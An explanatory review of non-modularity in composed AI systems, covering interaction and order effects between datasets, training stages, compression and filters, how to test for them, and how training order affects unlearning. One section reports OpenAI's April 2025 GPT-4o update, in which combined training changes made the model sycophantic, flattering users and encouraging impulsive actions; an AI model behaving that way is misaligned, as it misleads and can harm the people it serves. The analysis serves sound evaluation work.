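# Non-modularity in composed AI systems: how the order and combination of components change behaviour

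## What it means for AI components to be modular, and why they often are not

An AI system is built from *components*, such as datasets, training stages, trained models, compression steps, prompts, filters, tools and agents. Each component affects what the finished system does, and an engineer can change each one separately. *Composition* means putting components together, either inside one model or by connecting them while the system runs. A component is *modular* if its effect stays the same whatever the other components are. Many AI components are not modular, because their effect depends on what else is in the system and sometimes on the order in which engineers applied them. This makes it harder to assemble and test a system, and to find out which component caused an output.

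*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what text comes next. The app's developer then trains this base model further on patient data from two unrelated hospitals. Suppose the developer also writes a prompt, which is a set of instructions given to the model with every visit, and adds a filter that withholds any summary containing a home address. The app now has at least five components: a base model, two datasets, a prompt and a filter. If a summary leaves out a drug, any of the five could be at fault, or two of them in combination, and replacing one may change the effects of the other four.

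Real chains run much longer. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, and their method misses private deals. On the software side alone, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) sets out a reference stack of 48 open-source projects. This length matters more because problems in AI systems may not simply add up along the chain. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) warns that the risks from individual suppliers can interact and influence the final system in ways that are hard to deduce.

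### Composition in the weights and at run time

The behaviour of an LLM depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Some components change these weights. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. For each example, the training program measures the error in the model's output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. *Pruning* removes weights that seem redundant. *Quantization* stores weights at lower numerical precision, for instance using 4 bits per weight, which allow 16 different values, instead of 16 bits. The survey *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a loss of accuracy at low precision as a drawback of quantization.

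An *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that developers train while keeping the original weights fixed. The common low-rank form adds the product *BA* of two thin matrices to a weight matrix *W*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the adapter holds 131,072 numbers, or 1/128 as many. Developers adopted adapters to reduce the resources needed for fine-tuning, but *Compression Trinity* (Mozaffari, 2026) uses them to recover accuracy lost to pruning and quantization. The same kind of component can therefore serve different purposes depending on the components around it.

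According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements in general-purpose AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. When developers use these techniques to change the model's weights, the result is a single set of numbers in which the changes are not stored separately. If a clinic fine-tunes a model on records from two hospitals, for example, nobody can open the model and remove the second hospital's records.

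The prompt and the filter, by contrast, are combined with the model only when the app runs, and they act on the text passing in and out of it. Retrieval systems, which look up documents and add them to the prompt, work the same way, as do tools that a model can call. The developer can quickly switch any of these off, but that does not make them modular, because the effect of switching off the filter still depends on which model is producing the summaries. An adapter can belong to either category, because a developer can load it next to the base model at run time or permanently add *BA* to *W*.

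### What a specification gives ordinary software

Software engineers have long built large systems out of parts by relying on *specifications*, which state what a component must produce for the inputs it may receive. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) uses a tax program as an example. One component computes adjusted gross income, another computes the deductions, and a third writes the return. For any given input, each component's output is either right or wrong. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the fault lies with the income component. Repairing a component should never make the whole program less correct, although it may expose a bug elsewhere that the old fault had hidden.

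The optimiser in a database query engine, an example from *Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024), comes very close to the definition of a modular component. It rearranges a query to make it run faster, and its specification requires that the answer stay the same. An engineer can therefore predict that swapping one optimiser for another will change the timing but not the answers.

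Learned components have no such guarantee. Nobody can write down a rule that separates correct summaries of a doctor's visit from incorrect ones, and Kästner and colleagues point out that developers use machine learning because they have no such rule. Developers instead measure accuracy on test examples, and accuracy figures do not combine the way guarantees do. Suppose three components run in sequence, each is right on 95% of inputs, and any single error spoils the result. The system is right 85% of the time if the errors fall on different inputs, about 86% if they are independent, and 95% if they all fall on the same inputs. If a later component can correct an earlier one's mistakes, the system's accuracy cannot be calculated from the three separate figures.

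Bencomo, Cabot and colleagues (2024) write that learned components often operate as black boxes, "the opposite of composable abstractions", so existing methods of safety assurance, which depend on composing abstractions, do not directly apply to them.

Ordinary software is not always modular either. Kästner and colleagues concede that most real specifications are informal, partial or unwritten, and they describe two plugins for the blogging program WordPress that conflict. One replaces the code `[:weather:]` with a forecast, and the other replaces the characters `:]` with a smiling face. If the smiley plugin runs first, it converts the end of the weather code, and the weather plugin finds nothing to replace, even though each plugin passed its own tests. A better specification is hard to imagine, because a plugin that required the unmodified blog post could not work after any other plugin,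 while one that accepted any prior change could guarantee the user almost nothing. Most plugins still work together most of the time, and Kästner and colleagues conclude that learned components make an old problem worse rather than create a new one.

Researchers disagree about how far better specifications could help. Stoica and colleagues think that much of the ambiguity in instructions to LLMs arises because being precise takes effort, and that developers can remove it with clarifying questions, tests and fixed output formats. The clinic's developer could require a list of drugs in a set format and check each one against the transcript. But as Stoica and colleagues note, format rules mostly govern an output's syntax, not its meaning. After checking the drug names, the developer still wouldn't know whether the summary conveys what the doctor was worried about. For that part of the task,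 the position of Kästner and colleagues looks stronger. The problem remains open, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both specification and verification among its priorities.

### Interaction, order effect and non-identifiability

Writers on AI systems use "non-modular" for at least three different properties. A system can have one without the others, and each needs a different remedy.

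*Interaction* is what remains of a joint effect after one has added up the separate effects. If *Y* is some measured outcome, then

Interaction = *Y*(A and B) − *Y*(A) − *Y*(B) + *Y*(neither).

Suppose an outcome is the product of two factors that both start at 1. Component A raises the first factor to 3, and component B raises the second to 4. A alone raises the outcome from 1 to 3, a gain of 2, and B alone raises it from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. The separate gains add up to 5, but A and B together raise the outcome to 12, a gain of 11. The interaction is 12 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 6. An engineer who tested A and B only in isolation and added their gains would predict an outcome of 6, half the actual value.

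An *order effect* occurs when changing the order of two operations changes the outcome. For example, capitalising every letter in "Ab" and then deleting all capitals leaves nothing, but deleting the capitals first and then capitalising what remains leaves "B". Operations can interact without an order effect, as in multiplication, where 3 × 4 equals 4 × 3.

Components are *non-identifiable* if different ones could have produced the same final behaviour. For example, 5 is both 2 + 3 and 1 + 4, so nobody can tell from the 5 alone which pair was added. This is true even though addition has no interaction (adding 3 always adds 3) and no order effect. An order effect can even help with identification. Someone who knows that the text began as "Ab" can tell from the final "B" which operation came first.

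Interaction matters to people who need to predict what a new combination of components will do, and order effects matter to those who schedule the steps. Non-identifiability matters most to an investigator who has only the finished system and no record of how it was made.

### The supply chain as a graph

Hopkins and colleagues give the most explicit formal account of non-modularity in AI supply chains. They represent a chain as a directed graph *G* = (*V*, *E*). Each node in *V* is a component, which in their analysis is a model or a dataset, and each arrow in *E* runs from a component to something made with it. A node's *parents* are the components with arrows pointing directly to it, and its *ancestors* are its parents, their parents and so on. Each node *v* has a mapping *h<sub>v</sub>*, the operation that turns its parents into *v*.

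The base model and the two hospital datasets are the three parents of the clinic's transcription model. Fine-tuning is the mapping from these parents to the transcription model. If the graph also shows the text used to train the base model, that text is an ancestor of the app but not a parent.

Hopkins and colleagues compare modular components to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when a builder joins them, and AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup. Their definition runs as follows. Fix the graph and a node *v* with ancestors *a*<sub>1</sub>, *a*<sub>2</sub> and so on. Non-modularity is present when there are two different sets of mappings,

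(*h<sub>v</sub>*, *h*<sub>*a*<sub>1</sub></sub>, *h*<sub>*a*<sub>2</sub></sub>, …) ≠ (*h′<sub>v</sub>*, *h′*<sub>*a*<sub>1</sub></sub>, *h′*<sub>*a*<sub>2</sub></sub>, …),

that give *v* the same behaviour. Put plainly, two different histories could have led to the same product.

This definition tests only for non-identifiability, meaning that the result does not determine which ancestors produced it. A system can therefore count as non-modular even when its parts are purely additive. If two ancestors are numbers and the final step adds them, 2 and 3 give the same result as 1 and 4, although each number contributes exactly its own value regardless of the other. The definition can also miss interactions between parts. If the final step always multiplies two primes, listed with the smaller first, each result has only one possible origin (6 can only come from 2 × 3), so the system does not count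 as non-modular. Yet the primes do interact. If an absent factor counts as 1, the interaction for 2 and 3 is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2.

The restrictions in that example matter because the definition also lets the final step *h<sub>v</sub>* vary. Without them, 6 could equally be 2 + 4. Read literally, the definition is therefore very easy to satisfy, and an investigator who knows the final step, or has kept records of the ingredients, faces a much narrower problem than the definition implies. The definition does suit the purposes Hopkins and colleagues have in mind, such as tracing failures, assigning liability and distributing royalties, because these all start from a finished product. It doesn't help someone decide whether to add a second hospital's data. Even a test that establishes that a model descends from a particular base model doesn't show what the base model contributed to a given output.

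A developer generally sees only the nodes a few steps upstream in the graph. Hopkins and colleagues call links among more distant ancestors "hidden interactions", which are different from the arithmetical remainder defined above. In their example, the dataset behind a base model has also fed into the dataset for fine-tuning. A developer who doesn't know about the overlap may end up with a model that is overconfident on the shared portion and have no reason to check for it. They also describe "dispersed control", in which somebody upstream changes a component and no adjustment downstream can restore the old behaviour. Two case studies, on explanations and on fairness, follow such effects along a chain.

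### Blending and cascades

In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh (2026) modify the soup comparison, which implies that everything blends. They say that parts of a supply chain can instead resemble a salad, with ingredients that can still be picked out. Whether components blend, they say, depends on which components they are, how strongly they affect one another, and the level of detail at which someone examines them.

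What counts as a component also depends on the level of detail. To an outside auditor, a content-moderation service is one component, but the company that runs it sees a model, filters on the model's output, a queue for human review and a layer of customer settings. The auditor could find the service modular as a unit while the company's engineers struggle with interactions inside it. Anyone who claims that a component is modular therefore needs to say where its boundary lies.

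Neumann and Singh use the term *cascade* for the process by which components influence one another through a series of inputs and outputs. They say a cascade can amplify, dampen or cancel the effects of its components. They give the example of an imaginary mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee types that she feels overwhelmed, and a database supplies her recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies all this as a crisis, which triggers an intervention plan, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply to match, so a passing remark has turned into a formal report. If there was an error, it was in the classification, but the classifier might well have produced a different result without the messages from the database. The classification also determined which components ran next, so the composition itself depended on the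 input. Neumann and Singh expect more of this from AI agents, which choose their tools while they work.

Neumann and Singh use "non-modularity" to mean effects that emerge from the combination of components. This is close to interaction as defined above but fairly different from the definition they cite from Hopkins and colleagues, so a reader of both papers can easily take evidence for one property as evidence for the other. Their paper is also an argument about how to audit systems, and it offers examples but no measurements. At one point it attributes non-modular interactions to all supply chains, which is more than the examples establish and is hard to reconcile with the salad example. How much a particular pair of components interacts should be measured case by case.

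### Four causes

Without specifications for two components, nobody has ruled out an interaction between them, and nobody can show which one failed when the output is poor. The missing specification does not by itself make the components interact. An engineer can check each intermediate figure in the tax program, but the intermediate products in the clinic's app are a model's judgement and a filter's judgement, each acceptable most of the time.

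Components that share parameters interfere with each other. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0. A round of training on dataset A moves the weight halfway to 1, and a round on dataset B moves it halfway to 3. Training on A alone gives 0.5, and training on B alone gives 1.5. Training on A and then B gives 1.75, which is 0.25 less than the sum of the separate effects, so the two datasets interact. Order also matters, because training on B and then A gives 1.25. The cause is non-identifiable from the final weight, since 1.75 could also have come from one round on a single dataset with a target of 3.5. If A and B acted on separate weights, the interaction and the order effect would disappear. A real model has billions of weights, and any one of them may serve many behaviours. This is part of the reason why, as Stoica and colleagues observe, finding the root of an error is far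 from trivial even with access to every parameter.

**Parts adapted to one another's outputs.** Kästner and colleagues note that models may learn to compensate for common mistakes in their inputs. Suppose the clinic's model routinely writes the doses of one drug ten times too high, and the developer has trained a correcting step that divides every dose of that drug by ten. The two work together until the base-model provider fixes the error, after which the correcting step divides correct doses by ten. Improving one component has made the system worse, which can also happen in an image-captioning system that Kästner and colleagues discuss. The components need not share any weights for this to happen, because one has learned from examples to depend on the other's errors.

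**Non-linear functions.** Components can interact even when they are separate, frozen and perfectly understood, if something in the system responds out of proportion to its input. For example, suppose the clinic's filter blocks any summary with a risk score above 10. A chattier prompt adds 6 to the score, and a dataset full of personal detail also adds 6. Either change alone has no visible effect, but together they block the summary. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formalises this pattern with two agents that can reach a forbidden outcome only by pooling their capabilities. Spera grants that the mathematics is not new, and he has a commercial interest in the conclusion through a related patent filing. Neural networks contain many such thresholds, but their layers can also interact without one, because stacking layers multiplies their effects. If one layer scales its input by *w*<sub>1</sub>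 and the next by *w*<sub>2</sub>, the output is *w*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> times the input, so changes to the two weights combine like the factors 3 and 4 above.

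## Testing whether components interact

An engineer can test whether two components interact by building the system with neither, with each alone and with both, and measuring the same outcome each time. If the components can go in either order, the engineer builds the version with both once in each order, making five versions in all. The main difficulty is deciding what to measure and how many combinations are worth building.

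### Choosing the outcome and the baseline

The choice of outcome matters because two components can interact on one measure and not on another. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) edited facts in a model with 8 billion weights and pruned a quarter of those weights. Swapping the order of the two steps changed the model's score on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, by a third of a point, but changed the success rate of the edits by 24 points. It's best to choose the outcome before seeing any results, since anyone who tries enough measures will eventually find one that shows a striking interaction.

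The result can also depend on how the version with neither component is defined. If A is an extra dataset, leaving it out also shortens training, so a change in the outcome might come from the amount of training rather than what the data contain. Replacing A with an equal amount of neutral text separates the two possibilities. If A is a new prompt, "without A" could mean the old prompt or no prompt, and the interaction may differ between them. Everything else should stay the same in all the versions, including the test questions and the scoring method.

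Some pairs of components can run in only one order. For example, a filter on a model's output must run after the model. In such cases the engineer builds four versions, and there is no order effect to measure.

### A worked example

Suppose A and B are two datasets for fine-tuning, and the outcome is the percentage of test prompts to which the model gives a harmful answer. These figures are invented:

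| Version | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2% |
| A alone | 3% |
| B alone | 4% |
| A, then B | 30% |
| B, then A | 12% |

Training on A alone raises the rate from 2% to 3%, and training on B alone raises it to 4%, so the rate with both would be 5% if the effects were additive. Training on A then B gives 30%, an interaction of 30 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 25 points. Training on B then A gives 12%, an interaction of 12 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 7 points. The order effect is 30 − 12 = 18 points, which is also the difference between the two interactions. Training on B first is better, but the two datasets are still not modular because 7 points of interaction remain.

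Rates measured on a limited number of prompts vary by chance. If each version answers its own 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the 25-point interaction is

√[(0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 1,000] ≈ 0.017,

or about 1.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side, from about 22 to 28 points, so chance is a very poor explanation for this interaction. The 7-point interaction has a standard error of 1.4 points and an interval of about 4 to 10. With only 100 prompts per version, that interval would run from slightly below zero to almost 16, and the engineer could not rule out that B then A has no interaction at all. Small effects of single components are hard to detect as well. Even with 1,000 prompts, A's own effect of 1 point has a standard error of 0.7, so it could easily be zero.

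Giving all five versions the same 1,000 prompts usually makes the estimate more precise, because some prompts tend to draw harmful answers from every version. The engineer then calculates the interaction for each prompt, and the standard error from how much those values vary.

Training usually shuffles the examples at random, so two runs on the same data can produce slightly different models. Testing on more prompts does not reduce this variation, and the standard error of 1.7 points does not include it, because it applies only to the models the engineer trained. Before claiming that the datasets themselves interact, the engineer should train each version several times and check that the interaction is large compared with the variation between runs.

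### Interaction depends on the scale

Whether two components interact can depend on whether their separate effects are expected to add or multiply. In another invented example, a system gives harmful answers 2% of the time with neither component, 4% with A alone, 6% with B alone and 12% with both. A adds 2 percentage points and B adds 4, so if the effects add, the expected rate with both is 8%. The actual rate is 4 points higher (12 − 4 − 6 + 2 = 4), which is an interaction. But A also doubles the rate and B triples it, so if the effects multiply, the expected rate is 2% × 2 × 3 = 12%, which equals the actual rate, and there is no interaction.

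Logistic regression, a standard method for analysing percentages, uses another scale, on which effects multiply odds instead of rates (a rate of 12% has odds of 12 to 88). On that scale these components interact slightly, because the odds with both are about 5% higher than the separate effects predict. The sign of an interaction can also depend on the scale. If the rate with both components were 10%, it would be 2 percentage points above the additive prediction and 2 below the multiplicative one.

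Which scale to use depends on the question. A company that handles a million requests will mostly care about the number of harmful answers. The 4-point interaction matters for that purpose because it means 40,000 more harmful answers than adding the separate effects would predict. A multiplicative scale is often more natural for testing whether two components work independently. If each of two filters stops half of the harmful answers that reach it, together they let through a quarter. On an additive scale this counts as an interaction, even though neither filter affects how well the other works.

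Some conclusions don't depend on the scale. Suppose A raises the rate from 2% to 4% when B is absent but lowers it from 6% to 5% when B is present. No change of scale that keeps higher rates higher can remove that interaction. Whether an order effect exists doesn't depend on the scale either, because two rates that are equal on one scale are equal on all of them. The first example still shows an interaction on a multiplicative scale, since multiplying the separate effects predicts only 2% × 1.5 × 2 = 6% with both datasets, far below the 30% for A then B.

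### Order-free Error and Order Sensitivity

Kolbeinsson and colleagues designed two metrics for *interventions*, which are changes to an already trained model, such as compressing it, editing a fact or *unlearning*. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Both metrics start from a score κ between 0 and 1, where higher is better. For edits, κ might measure how well the model reproduces the new facts. If the engineer has already chosen how strongly to apply each intervention, the definitions are

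Order-free Error = 1 − max(κ(A then B), κ(B then A))

Order Sensitivity = |κ(A then B) − κ(B then A)|.

An engineer can also test a range of strengths, for example pruning from 25% to 75% of the weights. Each order then gives a curve. With the range of strengths scaled to a length of 1, Order-free Error becomes the area above the higher of the two curves, and Order Sensitivity the area between them. Lower is better for both metrics.

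*Composable Interventions for Language Models* is inconsistent about the first metric. The text describes the area above the *maximum* of the two curves, which scores the better order, but the formula has a *minimum*, which scores the worse one. The results show that the researchers used the maximum. Edit success was 70.11% when they edited the model with MEMIT and then pruned it, and 94.59% when they pruned it first. The maximum gives an error of 0.05 and the minimum gives 0.30. The paper reports 0.05, together with an Order Sensitivity of 0.24.

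Despite its name, Order-free Error measures the error under the better order. That is reasonable for a developer who carries out both steps and can choose their order. It is misleading for a supplier who edits a model and passes it to customers who then prune it, because the supplier is stuck with the worse order. The supplier can find the error for that order by adding the two metrics, since 1 − max + (max − min) = 1 − min. Here the sum is 0.30, apart from rounding.

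Neither metric measures interaction as defined earlier. Suppose an editing method has a success score of 0.6 alone and 0.6 when combined with pruning, whichever is applied first. Its Order-free Error is 0.4, even though pruning did not change the score. Kolbeinsson and colleagues recommend also comparing the score after the first intervention with the score after both. This comes closer, but fully calculating the interaction also requires the score with neither intervention and the score with only the second.

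### The cost of testing many components

Testing two components takes at most five versions, but the number grows quickly. Ten optional components have 1,024 subsets. All ten together can go in 3,628,800 orders, and counting every order of every subset gives 9,864,101 versions. A more realistic plan is to test the baseline, each component alone and all 90 ordered pairs, which comes to 101 versions. At 1,000 prompts each, this plan requires scoring 101,000 answers, as well as a great deal of training if the components are training stages.

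Even if none of the 90 ordered pairs interacted, about four or five of the 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance. Before acting on an apparent interaction, the engineer should therefore measure that pair again on fresh prompts.

Testing pairs also misses effects that occur only when three components are combined. Suppose three changes to the clinic's app each add 4 to a summary's risk score, and the filter again blocks anything above 10. Any two changes bring the score to only 8, but all three bring it to 12, so the filter blocks the summary. If there were no three-way interaction, the engineer could predict the outcome with all three changes by adding the results for the three pairs, subtracting the results for the three single changes and adding the baseline. Here those results are all zero, so the engineer would wrongly predict that the filter will block nothing.

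Kolbeinsson and colleagues found it impractical to test all combinations of three or more interventions, so they tried one set of three in all six orders. In one model, edit success was 94% for editing followed by pruning and 89% for unlearning followed by editing, but only 75% for unlearning, editing and pruning in that order. Adding the losses from the two pairs would have predicted at least 83%, the figure if editing alone had worked perfectly, so the results for pairs were a poor guide to the full sequence in this case.

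### Combinatorial testing

People who test ordinary software have faced the same explosion of combinations for decades, and they have a much cheaper way to cover pairs. A pairwise *covering array* is a set of tests in which every pair of settings occurs at least once, whatever the other settings happen to be. For ten components that are each either present or absent, six tests are enough:

- Test 1 includes all ten components.
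- Each component also appears in two of the other five tests. There are exactly ten ways to choose two tests out of five, so every component can have a different choice.

Any two components are both present in test 1. Since they are assigned different sets of tests, each appears without the other in at least one test. Between them they appear in at most four of the five remaining tests, so at least one test has neither.

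Testing the effects of order needs a different design. A *sequence covering array* is a set of tests in which every group of steps of a chosen size appears in every possible order, though other steps may come in between. For pairs, two tests are enough, however many steps there are. The engineer runs all the steps in any sequence and then in reverse, so that each step comes before any other step in one test and after it in the other.

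These designs need few tests because they look for failures and don't measure interactions. Six results are too few to determine the separate interactions of 45 pairs. If test 4 fails, the engineer knows that something in it caused the failure, but has to run more tests to find out which component or combination. *TestifAI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier work on deep learning, which used covering arrays to produce varied tests but did not model how interactions affect a system's behaviour.

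The number of failures a covering array finds depends on how many conditions must coincide to trigger each one. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, give the example of a two-condition failure in a microwave oven, which fails only when the power is on high and the timer is set to 20 minutes. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. No failure in the collection needed more than six conditions. Testing all pairs would have revealed 97% of the faults behind 109 recalls of medical devices, but it caught only about half of the engine and interface bugs in Remote Agent, a NASA program that planned a spacecraft's operations without human help.

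If no failure needs more than four conditions, testing every combination of four is as effective as testing every possible combination. Kuhn and colleagues estimate that for a device with 20 inputs, each with 10 possible values, covering every combination of four would take about 20,000 tests, compared with 10<sup>20</sup> for exhaustive testing. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards agency, recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors, but states that this does not guarantee finding every defect.

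The same numbers may not apply to AI systems. Error reports contain only the failures that somebody noticed, and people are probably least likely to notice failures that need many conditions. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well for software whose behaviour depends on sequences of events, which includes systems where the order of components affects behaviour.

#### Covering arrays on AI systems

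*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) reports the most informative test of covering arrays on AI models. Wan and Wang studied four models that answer questions about images. They damaged the images in five ways, such as blurring them, and the questions in another five, such as adding typing errors, each at four levels of strength. This gave 40 single changes and 400 combinations for each of 1,500 questions. In one case, a model correctly answered "black" when only the image was blurred and when only the question was garbled, but answered "brown" when both were damaged.

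For the two Qwen models, Wan and Wang selected the questions that the model answered correctly in its original form and after each of 40 single changes. Between 26% and 29% of these questions failed under at least one combination of changes, although fewer than 0.6% of all answers under combined changes were wrong. The share of questions that failed may be high partly because 400 combinations offer ten times as many chances to fail as 40 single changes. Random variation between runs explains few of the failures, because about 90% recurred when Wan and Wang repeated them.

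Wan and Wang then asked how many of the vulnerable questions an engineer would find with only 25 tests per question. Choosing combinations at random found about 43% of them in the Qwen models, pairwise covering arrays found 53–57%, and starting with the strongest damage found 65–68%. The best method, which tried combinations in an order learned from where other models had failed, found about 80%. Covering arrays did poorly because the failures occurred at particular combinations of settings for four factors (the type and strength of damage to the image and to the question), while a pairwise array guarantees only that every pair of settings from different factors is tested together. An engineer who has test results from earlier models should therefore use them before relying on coverage alone. All four models had at most 8 billion weights, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones.

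Order has received less attention. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues used a sequence covering array to rearrange the four options in multiple-choice questions. Six of the 24 possible arrangements are enough to cover every order of any three options. In several cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model, changed its answer in at least half of the arrangements.

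Other researchers have applied combinatorial methods to training data and to a model's internal workings. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study, found that skewed data could raise or lower performance, and that adding data did not necessarily correct the effects. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a method that tests combinations of neurons, though it may require a lot of computation for large models. None of these studies switches a system's components on and off, so they offer only indirect evidence about how many components a failure in an assembled AI system typically involves.

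### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One of the best-known cases of a developer blaming a combination of changes is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

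According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers often test many small adjustments to training separately, combine them in one model and then evaluate that model before release. The update it discusses combined changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including ones intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data.

OpenAI tested the combined model with automated evaluations of its personality and of skills such as mathematics and coding, and with safety evaluations that focused mainly on harm by malicious users. Expert staff also talked to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an *A/B test*, which compares how people respond to two versions. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI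 decided to release it because users had responded well. It later called that decision wrong.

In terms of the two-by-two test, OpenAI had built the version with everything combined, but none of its evaluations before release specifically tracked sycophancy, the outcome that went wrong. The A/B test was unlikely to fill this gap because its measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a reward based on those ratings to the model's training. If users tend to approve of flattery, that preference would have influenced both the training and the test.

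According to OpenAI, the changes in the update together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, for illustration, that a flattering answer scores 3 points less than an honest one on the main reward, and each of two changes to training shifts the comparison by 2 points in its favour. A developer who tested each change separately would see no problem, because the honest answer would still win by 1 point. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 1 point, and training starts to favour it.

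OpenAI does not claim to have established this. Its "early assessment" is that each change "may have played a part" when combined with the others. It thinks user feedback probably amplified the shift, and says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but reports no evidence of a broader effect. It gives no sycophancy scores for the separate changes, so interaction is only one possible explanation. Each change might have added a little sycophancy that nobody was measuring, and these effects might simply have added up. The user-feedback reward might also have caused most of the problem by itself.

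Withdrawing the update removed all the changes at once, so it could not distinguish between these explanations. To do that, OpenAI would have to measure sycophancy in models trained with different subsets of the changes. Testing every combination of the three changes it names would require eight models, even without varying the order or repeating any training runs.

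## Choosing the order of training stages

Developers train a language model in stages. They first *pretrain* it on a vast amount of general text, then usually fine-tune it in several rounds, for instance to follow instructions, to learn a specialist subject and to refuse dangerous requests. All the stages adjust the same weights, so two models trained on the same data in a different order can behave differently. Even if they seem alike, they can react differently to later changes.

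### Why order changes the result

Two training steps are enough to produce an order effect. Let θ be the model's weights. The *gradient* *g<sub>A</sub>* lists how quickly the error on dataset A rises as each weight increases. A training step on A moves the weights in the opposite direction, from θ to θ − η*g<sub>A</sub>*, where the *learning rate* η is a small number. If the weights move by a small amount *d*, the gradient changes by about *H<sub>A</sub>d*, where *H<sub>A</sub>* is the *curvature matrix*. Dataset B has its own gradient *g<sub>B</sub>* and curvature matrix *H<sub>B</sub>*.

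A step on A moves the weights by −η*g<sub>A</sub>*. At the new position, the gradient for B is no longer *g<sub>B</sub>* but about *g<sub>B</sub>* − η*H<sub>B</sub>g<sub>A</sub>*. Taking the second step with this gradient gives

A then B: θ − η*g<sub>A</sub>* − η*g<sub>B</sub>* + η²*H<sub>B</sub>g<sub>A</sub>*

B then A: θ − η*g<sub>A</sub>* − η*g<sub>B</sub>* + η²*H<sub>A</sub>g<sub>B</sub>*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

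(A then B) − (B then A) ≈ η²(*H<sub>B</sub>g<sub>A</sub>* − *H<sub>A</sub>g<sub>B</sub>*).

The difference is zero when the two products are equal. This happens if A and B depend on separate weights, because a step on one then leaves the gradient for the other unchanged. It also happens if neither gradient changes as the weights move, though in a real network that holds only over very short distances. With a single weight and errors that grow as the square of the distance from a best value, the difference is zero if A and B have the same best value. With many weights, sharing the best values is not always enough, because *H<sub>A</sub>H<sub>B</sub>* and *H<sub>B</sub>H<sub>A</sub>* can be different matrices.

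Since η is small, η² is tiny, but a stage has many steps. In the earlier example, a single weight starts at 0, A pulls it towards 1, and B pulls it towards 3. Suppose that each step covers 1% of the remaining distance instead of half. After one step on each dataset, the two orders give weights that differ by 0.0002. After 100 steps on each, A then B gives 2.13 and B then A gives 1.33, a difference of 0.80.

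### Order and unlearning in a small regression

The order of training also affects unlearning, which usually aims for *retrain equivalence*, meaning that the model makes the same predictions as one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* that a large class of methods cannot guarantee this for models trained in stages.

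Their theory uses *ridge regression*, in which each stage minimises the squared error on its own data plus a penalty for moving away from the previous weights. In the simplest case the model has one weight θ, every input is 1, and the penalty has a strength of 1. A stage with target *y* then minimises

(θ − *y*)² + (θ − θ<sub>previous</sub>)²,

which puts θ halfway between the target and its previous value. Let the target be 1 for A and 0 for B, and start from 0. Training on A moves the weight to 0.5, and training on B then moves it to 0.25. In the other order, B leaves the weight at 0 and A moves it to 0.5.

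Suppose the developer wants to remove A by *gradient ascent*, which reverses training by increasing the error on the unwanted data. With a step size of 0.1, each step adds 0.1 × 2(θ − 1) to the weight, so its distance from 1 grows by a factor of 1.2. The gap between the two models grows at the same rate, from 0.25 to about 1.55 after ten steps.

A model trained only on B would have a weight of 0. The A-then-B model comes closest to this after two steps, at −0.08, then overshoots to −0.56 after four. The B-then-A model needs four steps to reach −0.04. A developer who had only the finished model and dataset A could not tell whether to stop after two steps or four without knowing the training order.

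### The theorem of Yu and colleagues

Yu and colleagues extend this to linear models with more weights than training examples. They assume that training starts from zero, that the data in each stage come from continuous distributions, and that no input in the set to be forgotten is a combination of the others. They also assume at least as many randomly drawn test inputs as there are inputs to forget. Let *D<sub>t</sub>* be the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on *m* test inputs after *t* steps of gradient ascent. From some step onwards,

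*D<sub>t</sub>* ≥ (σ²‖*P*Δ‖² / 4*m*)(1 + ρ)<sup>2*t*</sup>.

Here Δ is the difference between the two sets of weights before unlearning, and *P*Δ is the part of it that affects predictions on the data to be forgotten. The number σ measures how strongly such differences affect predictions on the test inputs, and ρ is a positive growth rate that depends on the step size and the forgotten inputs. In the example above, ρ is 0.2. Once *D<sub>t</sub>* exceeds 4ε, the two models cannot both be within ε of the retrained model.

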